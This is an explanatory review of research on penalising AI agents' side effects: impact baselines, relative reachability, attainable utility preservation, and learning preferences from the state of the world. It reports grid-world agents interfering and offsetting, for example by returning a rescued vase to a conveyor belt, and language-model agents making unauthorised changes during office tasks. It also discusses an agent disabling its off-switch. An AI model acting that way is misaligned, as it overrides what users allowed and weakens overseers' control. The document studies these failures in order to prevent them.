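# Learning Which Side Effects Matter from Environmental Regularities, Without Human Labels

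## What is a side effect, and why does penalising it require weights?

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change that an agent causes but that its stated goal did not require. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and the quickest route goes through a vase of water. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because this saves a little time and breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward. A designer who foresees the accident can add a penalty for broken vases. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can foresee every such accident and set a penalty for it.

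One response is to penalise the agent for any change to the world. This penalty needs weights too, because a robot that crosses a room always changes something, even if it only stirs the air, and most of these changes matter to nobody. A line of research with core experiments from 2018 to 2021 therefore investigates whether an agent can learn how heavily to penalise each change from evidence that people didn't prepare for it, such as the state in which it finds a house or the usual order of events.

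Some authors reserve the term "side effect" for harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) studies *negative* side effects, meaning undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and sorts them by properties such as severity and reversibility. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) counts any change the goal did not explicitly prescribe as a side effect, whether good or bad. This wider definition is useful because it separates what changed from whether anyone minds.

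Side effects are a problem for language model agents as well as toy robots. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For example, an agent might answer a customer's email as asked but also comment on an internal ticket. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. On unambiguous tasks, the share among successful runs was 4.1%. To count unauthorised changes, the researchers had to specify which changes the user had permitted for every task, which is feasible for a benchmark but much less so for a household.

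### A goal omits what should stay the same

Most of this research describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent chooses an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $r$ assigns a number to the result. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises total reward over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay.

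The full state of a real room is too detailed to value directly, so designers describe it by features: measurable properties such as the number of broken vases. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use a reward that is a weighted sum of features,

$$r(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots + \theta_n f_n(s).$$

Each $\theta_i$ is a weight. A strongly negative weight on broken vases makes the robot go around the vase. Leaving broken vases out of the sum has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero, so a designer who forgot about them has in effect specified that breaking them doesn't matter.

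This omission resembles the frame problem in logic, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A formal account of an action has to cover what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) gives the example of ten light bulbs, which have 1,024 possible on-and-off states. Flipping one switch changes one bulb, and a usable description of the flip should not have to list all 1,024 states. Without some shortcut, the description needs a great many "frame axioms", which state what an action does not change. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives the example that a robot's dropping something does not affect an object's colour.

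When describing an action, it is convenient to assume by default that anything the description does not mention stays the same. Goals have no equally simple default. No agent can literally obey the instruction "change nothing else", and even a ban on irreversible changes forbids too much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that such a ban would stop an agent from making an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible. The obvious alternative is to write out the exceptions and constraints by hand, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a collection of small test environments, dismisses this as laborious and brittle.

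Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans restated the difficulty in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) by splitting the true reward into two parts. One part concerns the task, which designers can anticipate fairly well because they built the agent for it. The other concerns how to treat the rest of the environment, where designers are far more likely to leave something out. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for this second part.

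### The impact penalty and its baselines

An impact penalty is a term that the designer subtracts from the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. In general form,

$$r_{\text{total}}(s_t) = r_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \lambda \sum_i w_i\, d_i(s_t, b_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state at time $t$, and $b_t$ is the baseline state it is compared with. Each $d_i$ measures how far the two states differ in one respect, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that difference. $\lambda$ sets how much the whole penalty counts against the task reward. At a suitable $\lambda$, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through it, but the large reward for a finished omelette still outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs.

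The most natural baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. It works when only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so agents with two of the three penalties they tried took the sushi off the belt. Preventing a change that other people or processes would have caused is called interference.

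A second baseline, inaction, is the state the world would be in now had the agent never done anything. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent no longer has an incentive to interfere. But this baseline can give the agent an incentive to undo what it was rewarded for. In another test, a vase rides the belt towards a fall, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which the researchers call offsetting.

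Stepwise inaction, the third common baseline, compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty applies to each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue afterwards. The method has to simulate forward from both states to detect delayed damage, such as when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it falls two steps later. Inaction can also be a poor standard of harmlessness. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing, so with this baseline there is no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

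*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) observes that each of the three baselines assumes something about how the world comes to suit people's purposes. One assumes that the starting state already suits them, another that natural processes will bring about a state that does, and the third that those processes keep adjusting in response to what the agent does.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

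With a baseline in place, the penalty still needs a measure of distance from it. An early idea was to ask whether the agent could get back to the baseline at all. Every irreversible act then earns the maximum penalty, and once one vase is in pieces the next ninety-nine are free. Krakovna and colleagues replaced this with relative reachability, which asks how many states the agent has put out of reach. They first define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

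$$\mathrm{Reach}(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The value is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty averages the losses over the set $S$ of all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\mathrm{Reach}(b_t; s) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

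Breaking a second vase removes further states and so costs more.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which need not resemble anything a person wants. For each, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on pursued that goal as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty and the full reward are

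$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|, \qquad r_{AUP}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a)}{\mathrm{Scale}(s)}.$$

$\mathrm{Scale}(s)$ is usually the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The absolute value penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise that gain.

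### Equal weights are still weights

Neither formula shows a $w_i$, which makes both look as if they had avoided the question of what matters. Krakovna and colleagues made the weights visible by writing the two measures as cases of one expression,

$$d(s_t; b_t) = \sum_x w_x\, g\big(V_x(b_t) - V_x(s_t)\big).$$

For relative reachability, $x$ runs over states, $V_x$ is the reachability of state $x$, $g$ keeps only losses, and every weight is $1/|S|$. For AUP, $x$ runs over auxiliary goals, $V_x$ is how well the agent could pursue goal $x$, $g$ is the absolute value, and every weight is $1/n$, up to the scaling. Choosing a plain average therefore means treating every state, or every auxiliary goal, as equally important.

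A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of that decision. A robot can cross a room by a straight path, which breaks a vase, or by a detour, which requires moving a chair. Both routes stir the air, but the detour stirs more of it because it is longer. Suppose the state description divides the air into small parcels and the penalty counts changes.

| Route | Vases broken | Chairs moved | Air parcels displaced | Penalty, all weights 1 | Penalty, weights 100, 1 and 0 |
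|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 1 | 0 | 400 | 401 | 100 |
| Detour | 0 | 1 | 600 | 601 | 1 |

With equal weights, the robot should break the vase to stir less air. Changing $\lambda$ does not help, because it multiplies both totals. If the air is merged into a single feature, stirred or not, each route has a total of 2, and the robot still breaks the vase because the straight path is quicker. Only unequal weights, as in the last column, produce the ranking anyone would want.

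Relative reachability handles reversible changes better. Without discounting, it doesn't penalise the robot for moving the chair, which can be put back, but does penalise it for breaking the vase, which can't be repaired. However, it can penalise stirring the air even more, because some stirring is also irreversible. Suppose the vase is either intact or broken, the chair has four possible positions, and the room contains two pockets of warm air, each of which mixes permanently with the rest once the robot walks through it. All 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 states are reachable at the start. Breaking the vase makes 16 of them unreachable, a penalty of 1/2, while mixing both pockets makes 24 unreachable, a penalty of 3/4. Weighting every state equally therefore gives more weight to the things that the description divides more finely.

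*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats a larger example of the same problem, in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It will choose a little toxic waste over a lot of harmless oxygen, and adjusting $\lambda$ can prevent this only by making the AI shut the plant. A penalty can also fail to work at all. The entry *low impact* notes that every act disturbs every particle within its causal reach to some degree, so a penalty that counts disturbed particles is at its maximum for every act and cannot influence the choice between them.

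However, Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to keep the agent from causing a harmful side effect in a grid world. They argue that the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others, so protecting arbitrary goals also protects the right one. That may well hold more widely, and researchers still dispute whether a penalty can be value-agnostic, using no information about what people value. But the grid worlds are weak evidence about whether a penalty needs weights, because they contain little besides a crate, a person, an off-switch, a vase and a pallet. The designers left out everything else, including the air, which already gave most of the universe a weight of zero.

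Krakovna and colleagues conceded that people often value the reachability of some states much more than others, and proposed learning a separate weight for each state from human feedback. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) sets a stronger requirement that an agent must understand the value of everything around it relative to its objective in order to avoid negative side effects.

### What "without human labels" means

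Human feedback is the usual source of weights. A label is an explicit human judgement given for training, such as a rating, a comparison between two outcomes, a demonstration or a written penalty. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), domain experts and ethics specialists grade violations on a numerical scale, such as 1 to 3, and a planner adds up the points. *RLVP* (2026) attaches penalties to particular actions that a program can check, and reports a sixfold drop in destructive actions compared with training on outcomes alone. Labels work where people can list the bad actions in advance, so the case for doing without labels rests on the bad actions that nobody thought to list.

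If a vase has stood unbroken for years in a busy room, the people there have probably been walking round it, so its condition is evidence about what they value. A method that learns from the unbroken vase uses information about people, but it still counts as learning without labels because they avoided the vase for their own reasons, not to train a robot.

Human judgement can also enter without being recorded as a label, most easily through the choice of features. Shah and colleagues, who infer preferences from a single state of the world, say they wrote their features by hand, including one for the number of broken vases. Their method inferred the weight on that feature, but a person had already decided that breakage was worth counting. The choice of representation can even determine whether anything has changed. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can be described as either a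 constant environment or a constantly changing one. AUP's auxiliary goals raise the same issue, and later experiments in SafeLife, a larger grid game, drew them from learned features instead.

Human knowledge can also enter through a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that designers build simulators and leave things out of them. The choice of $\lambda$ is another way in. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever scored best on a performance measure that represented the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. Shah and colleagues also tuned the corresponding number for every method they compared. A single number carries much less information than a full set of weights, but in both cases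 someone who knew the right answer chose it.

The selection of training data may be the hardest of these inputs to notice. Amodei and colleagues suggested that an agent could learn a general penalty by training on many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. But whoever chooses the tasks also determines what recurs across them. A model trained only on tidy living rooms will treat a child's half-built tower of blocks as unusual, even though nobody labelled the tower a mess.

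## Can a penalty on side effects do without any information about human values?

### Armstrong's bucket of water

The best-known argument that a side-effect penalty needs some information about human values is a thought experiment from Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019). A robot has to cross a shallow pool to reach its destination. A bucket at the edge holds water with a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way.

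Whether anyone can undo the kick depends on what they want back. If they care only about having roughly that much water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they care about the salts, restoring the water takes a lot of difficult work, and if they care about those exact molecules, it is impossible. Armstrong suggests that the bucket might hold, respectively, ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath that somebody's late husband took.

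The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Almost every action is irreversible in its details, so a penalty that forbids all irreversible change forbids all action.
2. A useful penalty must therefore treat some altered states as close enough to the original.
3. Which states are close enough depends on what people care about. Ordinary water and the bath water can be physically alike, yet the pool can replace only one of them.
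4. A useful penalty must therefore contain some information about what people care about.

Armstrong later added a paragraph explaining why the robot should not always go round the bucket. Almost any act would be a terrible loss under some possible set of values, so an agent that avoided every such act would do nothing. Sometimes the robot should kick the bucket, because nobody cares about the water and something valuable depends on speed.

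Two commenters tried to distinguish the cases without using preferences. Michael Cohen suggested looking at the cost of replacement, since spilling an expensive mixture sets back every goal the mixture was useful for, and a penalty like AUP might already penalize that spill more. Donald Hobson suggested looking at the later physical effects, which are much larger when a nuclear reactor needs the spilled water than when someone was about to tip it into the pool anyway. Both ideas deal with the industrial bucket but not with the bath water, which Armstrong gave as an example in his answer to Hobson. No machine needs the bath water, and replacing it with a physically similar bucketful costs nothing.

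### Some preferences, or none?

Armstrong thinks low impact requires information about some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can still agree on which acts have a low impact. For example, people who disagree about politics and religion mostly agree that a robot should avoid breaking vases but can ignore its effect on air currents.

Krakovna accepted the example and proposed two ways to add the missing information. A robot on its way to put out a fire could get a low $\lambda$, and the weights on reachable states or auxiliary goals could reflect the value of the water. She added that an agent can infer these weights from the starting state, as Shah and colleagues' method RLSP (Reward Learning by Simulating the Past) does, so people need not supply them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that an impact measure probably can't be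 both value-agnostic and useful, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. Krakovna was unsure whether a penalty that needs preferences has any advantage over learning the whole reward function, but suggested that a separate term for low impact would make the agent's reward easier to interpret.

Alexander Turner, who developed AUP, wanted a value-agnostic penalty because designers need a side-effect penalty most when they have failed to teach an agent human values. A penalty built on the same learned values would fail too. This is a good reason not to use one learned model both to teach the agent values and to penalize side effects. It is a weaker reason to reject a penalty that needs only the preferences most people share, since a method could learn those correctly and still get the rest wrong.

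Turner also thought the bucket example tested the wrong thing. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), he argued that an event's impact depends on how it affects agents' ability to get what they want, and only indirectly on how much it changes the world. For example, scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach changes an enormous number of particles but matters to no one. He told Armstrong that an AUP agent would walk round the bucket, and that the penalty is meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want.

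Krakovna replied that if the designer chooses AUP's auxiliary goals using information about people, then AUP is not value-agnostic and Turner does not disagree with Armstrong. If the designer uses no such information, nothing guarantees that AUP will penalise losing the treasured water more than losing the ordinary water. Turner called this a cogent summary but said that they still disagreed more deeply about what a penalty needs to do. A penalty on gaining power may work without any knowledge of what people want, because power helps with nearly every goal. But the same penalty would do little to protect the treasured bath water, which is useful for hardly any goal.

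A later formal account shows where the information would enter. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe an agent that doesn't yet know its true objective but will learn it at a later time $T$. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests defining a negative side effect in this setting as a reduction in the value still attainable under the unknown objective. In simplified form, the agent should choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

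$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t<T}\gamma^t\,\bar R(s_t)\;+\;\gamma^T\sum_R p(R)\,V^*_R(s_T)\right].$$

Here $p(R)$ is the probability the agent initially gives to each candidate objective $R$, $\bar R$ is the average reward under those probabilities, and $V^*_R(s_T)$ is the most the agent could still achieve from state $s_T$ if $R$ were the true objective. The second term rewards the agent for keeping its options open, much as AUP does, but each option counts in proportion to $p(R)$, so $p(R)$ serves as the weights $w_i$. Spreading $p(R)$ evenly is also a choice of weights, and it gives the widow's objective the same small weight as each of the many others.

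### Two households with the same record

The bucket example also shows a limit on every method that learns weights without labels. Suppose two households each keep a bucket of water beside a pool, with the same physical laws and no difference in their past or present that a robot could observe. The owner of bucket A would be glad to see it emptied, while the owner of bucket B treasures the water but has never shown it. Without labels, a method has no basis for giving the two buckets different weights.

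A label-free rule is a function $W$ that takes the record $o$ and returns weights. Since $o_A = o_B$, it follows that $W(o_A) = W(o_B)$, and the weights are wrong in at least one household. Reasoning with probabilities doesn't help. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two owners' true weights, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\theta_A \mid o)}{P(\theta_B \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid \theta_A)}{P(o \mid \theta_B)}\cdot\frac{P(\theta_A)}{P(\theta_B)}.$$

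When both sets of values make the record equally probable, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the agent keeps the odds its designer gave it. More computing power cannot change this, and a longer record helps only if the households begin to differ. Asking the owner would settle the matter, but the answer would be a human label.

How much harm this does depends on the stakes. Suppose household A loses $c$ if the robot goes round the bucket, and household B loses $L$ if the robot kicks it. If the robot kicks with probability $q$, A's average loss is $(1-q)c$ and B's is $qL$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $q = c/(c+L)$, and each household then loses $cL/(c+L)$ on average. With $c = 1$ and $L = 100$, the robot should almost always go round, and the worst average loss is just under 1. With $c = L = 100$, no rule can guarantee an average loss below 50. Caution is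 therefore a good substitute for knowledge when a detour causes little loss, as Turner assumed, but a poor one when the agent can reach an important goal only by changing something, as in the case Armstrong had in mind.

Real households rarely match so exactly. Someone who treasures a bucket of water will probably cover it or move it away from the pool, and an agent can treat either as evidence that the water matters. But the agent can learn what people value only from traces like these, and people leave the fewest when nothing has yet threatened what they value. An heirloom on a high shelf, for example, looks the same whether the family loves it or has forgotten it.

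### Even complete behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observing people, in any number of situations, would remove these ambiguities. They assume the observer has a perfect model of the environment and of the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every state, which is far more than any robot will have. They divide the person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

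Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, since for any policy $\pi$ there is a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. A person who steps around a vase every day might want it intact, might want it smashed but be very bad at acting on that preference, or might have no preferences.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and describe three absurd pairs that score very well:

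- The person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ regardless.
- The person wants only to do whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and does it.
- The person wants only to avoid doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and always picks the worst available action.

A short program can build each of these from $\pi$, so none is much longer than the shortest compatible pair. A fourth construction starts from the correct pair $(p,R)$, reverses the reward to $-R$, and replaces the planner with $-p$, which pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is unchanged and the program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

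Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their case, because the reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. The same kind of argument would also suggest that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics from the history of the universe, which few physicists would accept. But the argument about the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture, and that pair is the more alarming one for side effects because it changes the sign of every weight.

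Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the reversal with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call. Watching her play other hands would help, but they point out that anyone interpreting those hands already makes many assumptions about people. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that humans must share them, since our judgements of one another's motives so often agree. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong adds that people ascribe preferences to find out what others want and so help them get it, which is a different purpose from predicting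 behaviour.

### What assumptions about people can restore

A single observed state is weaker evidence than a complete policy. The policy and the physics together determine how probable each state is, so if two planner-reward pairs produce the same policy, any given state is equally probable under both. A photograph of the living room therefore can't distinguish between two pairs if the complete policy can't.

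The usual assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability but not always the best one. For a single choice,

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}}.$$

As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, $\beta = 0$ describes completely random choice, and a very large $\beta$ describes someone who always picks the best option. If $\beta$ could be negative, $-\beta$ and $-R$ would fit any behaviour exactly as well as $\beta$ and $R$, because both pairs have the same product. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the reversed pair.

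Suppose a resident has passed a vase ten times, and someone who didn't care about it would have a 1/2 chance of breaking it on each pass. The vase would survive all ten passes with probability 1/1,024 if the resident didn't care, and 0.93 if they did, with $\beta R$ higher by 5 for going round than for walking through. The intact vase therefore favours the careful resident by a factor of about 950. If $\beta$ were negative, though, it would favour a resident who wanted the vase broken, by the same factor. More passes would strengthen the evidence, but which resident it favours depends on the assumed sign of $\beta$.

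The scale of the rewards is still ambiguous, because doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A resident's behaviour can show that they mind broken vases more than scuffed carpets, but not how either compares with the task reward that a designer wrote, so someone still has to choose $\lambda$.

Assumptions of this kind can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour. Researchers in both fields find that many reward functions explain the same choices, and they assume that people maximise expected reward, with some randomness. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by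 16–24%. The trips were not labels, since the travellers were only trying to get somewhere. Route choice is a favourable case, though, because people choose routes often and usually know what they want from them.

A wrong assumption about how people choose can lead an observer to badly misjudge what they value. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports experiments on simulated people with various known biases. Treating them all as Boltzmann-rational impaired the inference far more than the differences between the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person sees only the nearer of two rewards and heads for it, and the observer wrongly concludes that the farther one can't be worth much more. In a house, the same mistake would lead the observer to take a neglected dripping tap as evidence that the owner doesn't mind water damage.

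Researchers have tried to assume less. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together. A few actions often fit several explanations, and human judges who saw the same actions gave a similar range. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about how the world works, which behaviour also only partly determines. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still finding out what is rewarding. It requires the person's total error to grow more slowly than time, so that the average error shrinks towards zero. This is a weaker assumption than that people already know what they want.

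Inference from a single state needs a further assumption about how the state came about. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as a choice its occupants made, and considers every sequence of human actions that could have led to it. To do this, an agent has to know what would have happened without those people. Shah and colleagues assumed that their agent knew the environment's dynamics because it is otherwise hard to tell whether people produced a feature of the room or it came about by itself.

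## How can an agent infer what people care about from the state it finds?

People can infer what someone wanted from very little physical evidence. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 people 23 pictures of an empty room, drawn as a seven-by-seven grid with a pile of cookie crumbs on one square. Participants learned that a visitor had entered through one of up to three doors and walked directly to one of three corners. They used sliders to rate how likely each door and each corner was.

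The researchers compared these ratings with the output of a computer model that reconstructs the visitor's walk. Given a scene $s$, the model assigns door $d$ and corner $g$ the probability

$$P(d,g \mid s) \;\propto\; P(d,g)\sum_{t} P(s \mid t)\,P(t \mid d,g),$$

where the sum runs over every path $t$ that the visitor could have taken. $P(t \mid d,g)$ is the probability that someone going from $d$ to $g$ would take that path, and the model assumes that people nearly always take one of the shortest. $P(s \mid t)$ is the probability that the crumbs would land where they did. It equals one divided by the length of the path if the path crosses that square, and zero otherwise. Crumbs that lie off every short route from a door therefore almost rule that door out.

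The model's probabilities correlated with the participants' average ratings at $r = 0.94$. A simpler statistical model, which used only the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the doors and corners, reached 0.49 even though the researchers had trained it on the participants' answers. In a second experiment, 160 people also saw which doors or corners the visitor had chosen on nine earlier visits, and the correlation was 0.91. Another 40 people drew the path they thought the visitor had taken. The share of drawn paths that used each door and corner correlated with the first group's ratings at 0.89, which suggests that the first group had also imagined paths. Lopez-Brau and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.76, when a room held two piles of crumbs and people had to judge whether one visitor or two had left them. The distance-based model reached 0.19 on that task.

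These figures show that people's inferences are much like the model's, but not that they are correct, because no visitor had really crossed the rooms. The participants also already knew that somebody had been there, whereas a robot in a house would have to work out which features of a room were caused by a person. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) describe how people do this in their review *Traces of Our Past*. Even infants associate the creation of order with an agent, but adults don't infer one when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order.

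To make this inference, an agent must combine knowledge of how goals lead to actions with knowledge of how actions leave traces. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators, but Lopez-Brau and colleagues recount that the monkeys fail to infer from a python's tracks that a python is nearby.

Children can infer what happened from traces such as crumbs, and what didn't happen from things left intact, such as an unbroken vase. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that when children see no trace of an action, they consider how hard it would have been to conceal one.

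### An intact vase after five crossings

Suppose a robot finds an intact vase in a hallway and wants to know whether the owner cares about it. Each time the owner crosses the hallway, an indifferent owner has a 50% chance of breaking the vase, and a careful one has a 5% chance. If crossings are independent and nobody replaces a broken vase, the vase survives five crossings with probability $0.5^5 = 0.031$ under the indifferent owner and $0.95^5 = 0.774$ under the careful one. If the robot initially thought both kinds of owner were equally likely, finding the vase intact after five crossings should make it about 96% sure that the owner is careful.

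| Crossings | Vase intact if owner is indifferent | Vase intact if owner is careful | Probability of a careful owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.774 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.599 | 99.8% |

If nobody ever passes the vase, it stays intact whatever the owner wants, so the odds that the owner cares about it don't change. In this example, a broken vase is weaker evidence than an intact one because careful owners also have accidents. Over five crossings, a careful owner has a 23% chance of breaking the vase and an indifferent owner a 97% chance, so a robot that finds it broken should be about 81% sure the owner is indifferent.

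*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the same idea in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes effort that people would have no reason to make under most possible sets of preferences, so an intact vase rules out most of them. Dust settles on a vase under almost any preferences, so a dusty vase reveals very little about what its owner wants.

The example gives the robot a count of crossings, which a real robot wouldn't have. A real robot would have to work out where the owner had probably walked, and that depends on what the owner wanted, which is what the robot is trying to learn.

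### How RLSP simulates the past

Shah and colleagues' method, RLSP, handles both problems at once by considering every past that could have led to the observed state. An earlier version appeared at a 2018 workshop as *The Implicit Preference Information in an Initial State*.

In this method, a hypothetical person, Alice, starts in some state $s_{-T}$ and acts for $T$ steps. The robot is then switched on and observes only the final state, $s_0$. It knows what actions Alice could take and how each action changes the world. It also has a list of features $f(s)$ and assumes that Alice's reward in each state is the weighted sum $\theta \cdot f(s)$. It has to infer the weights $\theta$.

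The robot could try every possible set of weights $\theta$, simulate what Alice would have done under each, and keep those for which her actions tend to lead to $s_0$, but that would take far too long. RLSP reaches a similar answer in four steps.

**Predict Alice's behaviour from a guess at her weights.** Alice is Boltzmann-rational, but she now makes a sequence of choices, so the value of an action has to include what follows from it:

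$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{\,Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}.$$

$V_t(s)$ is a smoothed version of the value of the best available action, and $\pi_t$ is Alice's policy at step $t$. The robot computes both backwards, starting from the last step.

**Compute how probable the observed state is.** The probability of one complete past, $\tau$, is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of each action and of each outcome. The robot sees only the end of the story, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there:

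$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = P(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\tau \mid \theta).$$

This is the same kind of sum over unseen paths as in the cookie-crumb model, but with a set of weights instead of a door and a corner.

**Adjust the weights to make the observed state more probable.** RLSP does this by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves $\theta$ a little in the direction that raises $\ln P(s_0 \mid \theta)$ fastest. That direction is

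$$\nabla_\theta \ln P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\,\sum_{t=-T}^{-1}\Big(f(s_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[F_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big] - F_t(s_t)\Big).$$

$F_t(s)$ is the expected total of each feature that Alice would accumulate from state $s$ until the robot is switched on. The bracket therefore compares the action she took in this imagined past with her typical action in the same state. If her action would be expected to lead to fewer broken vases than usual, the weight on broken vases goes down. The formula uses the expected result of her action rather than the actual one, because she didn't know the outcome when she chose it. Each past counts in proportion to its probability given $s_0$ and the current weights. The robot doesn't have to list the pasts one by one, since it can carry the totals forward from step to step.

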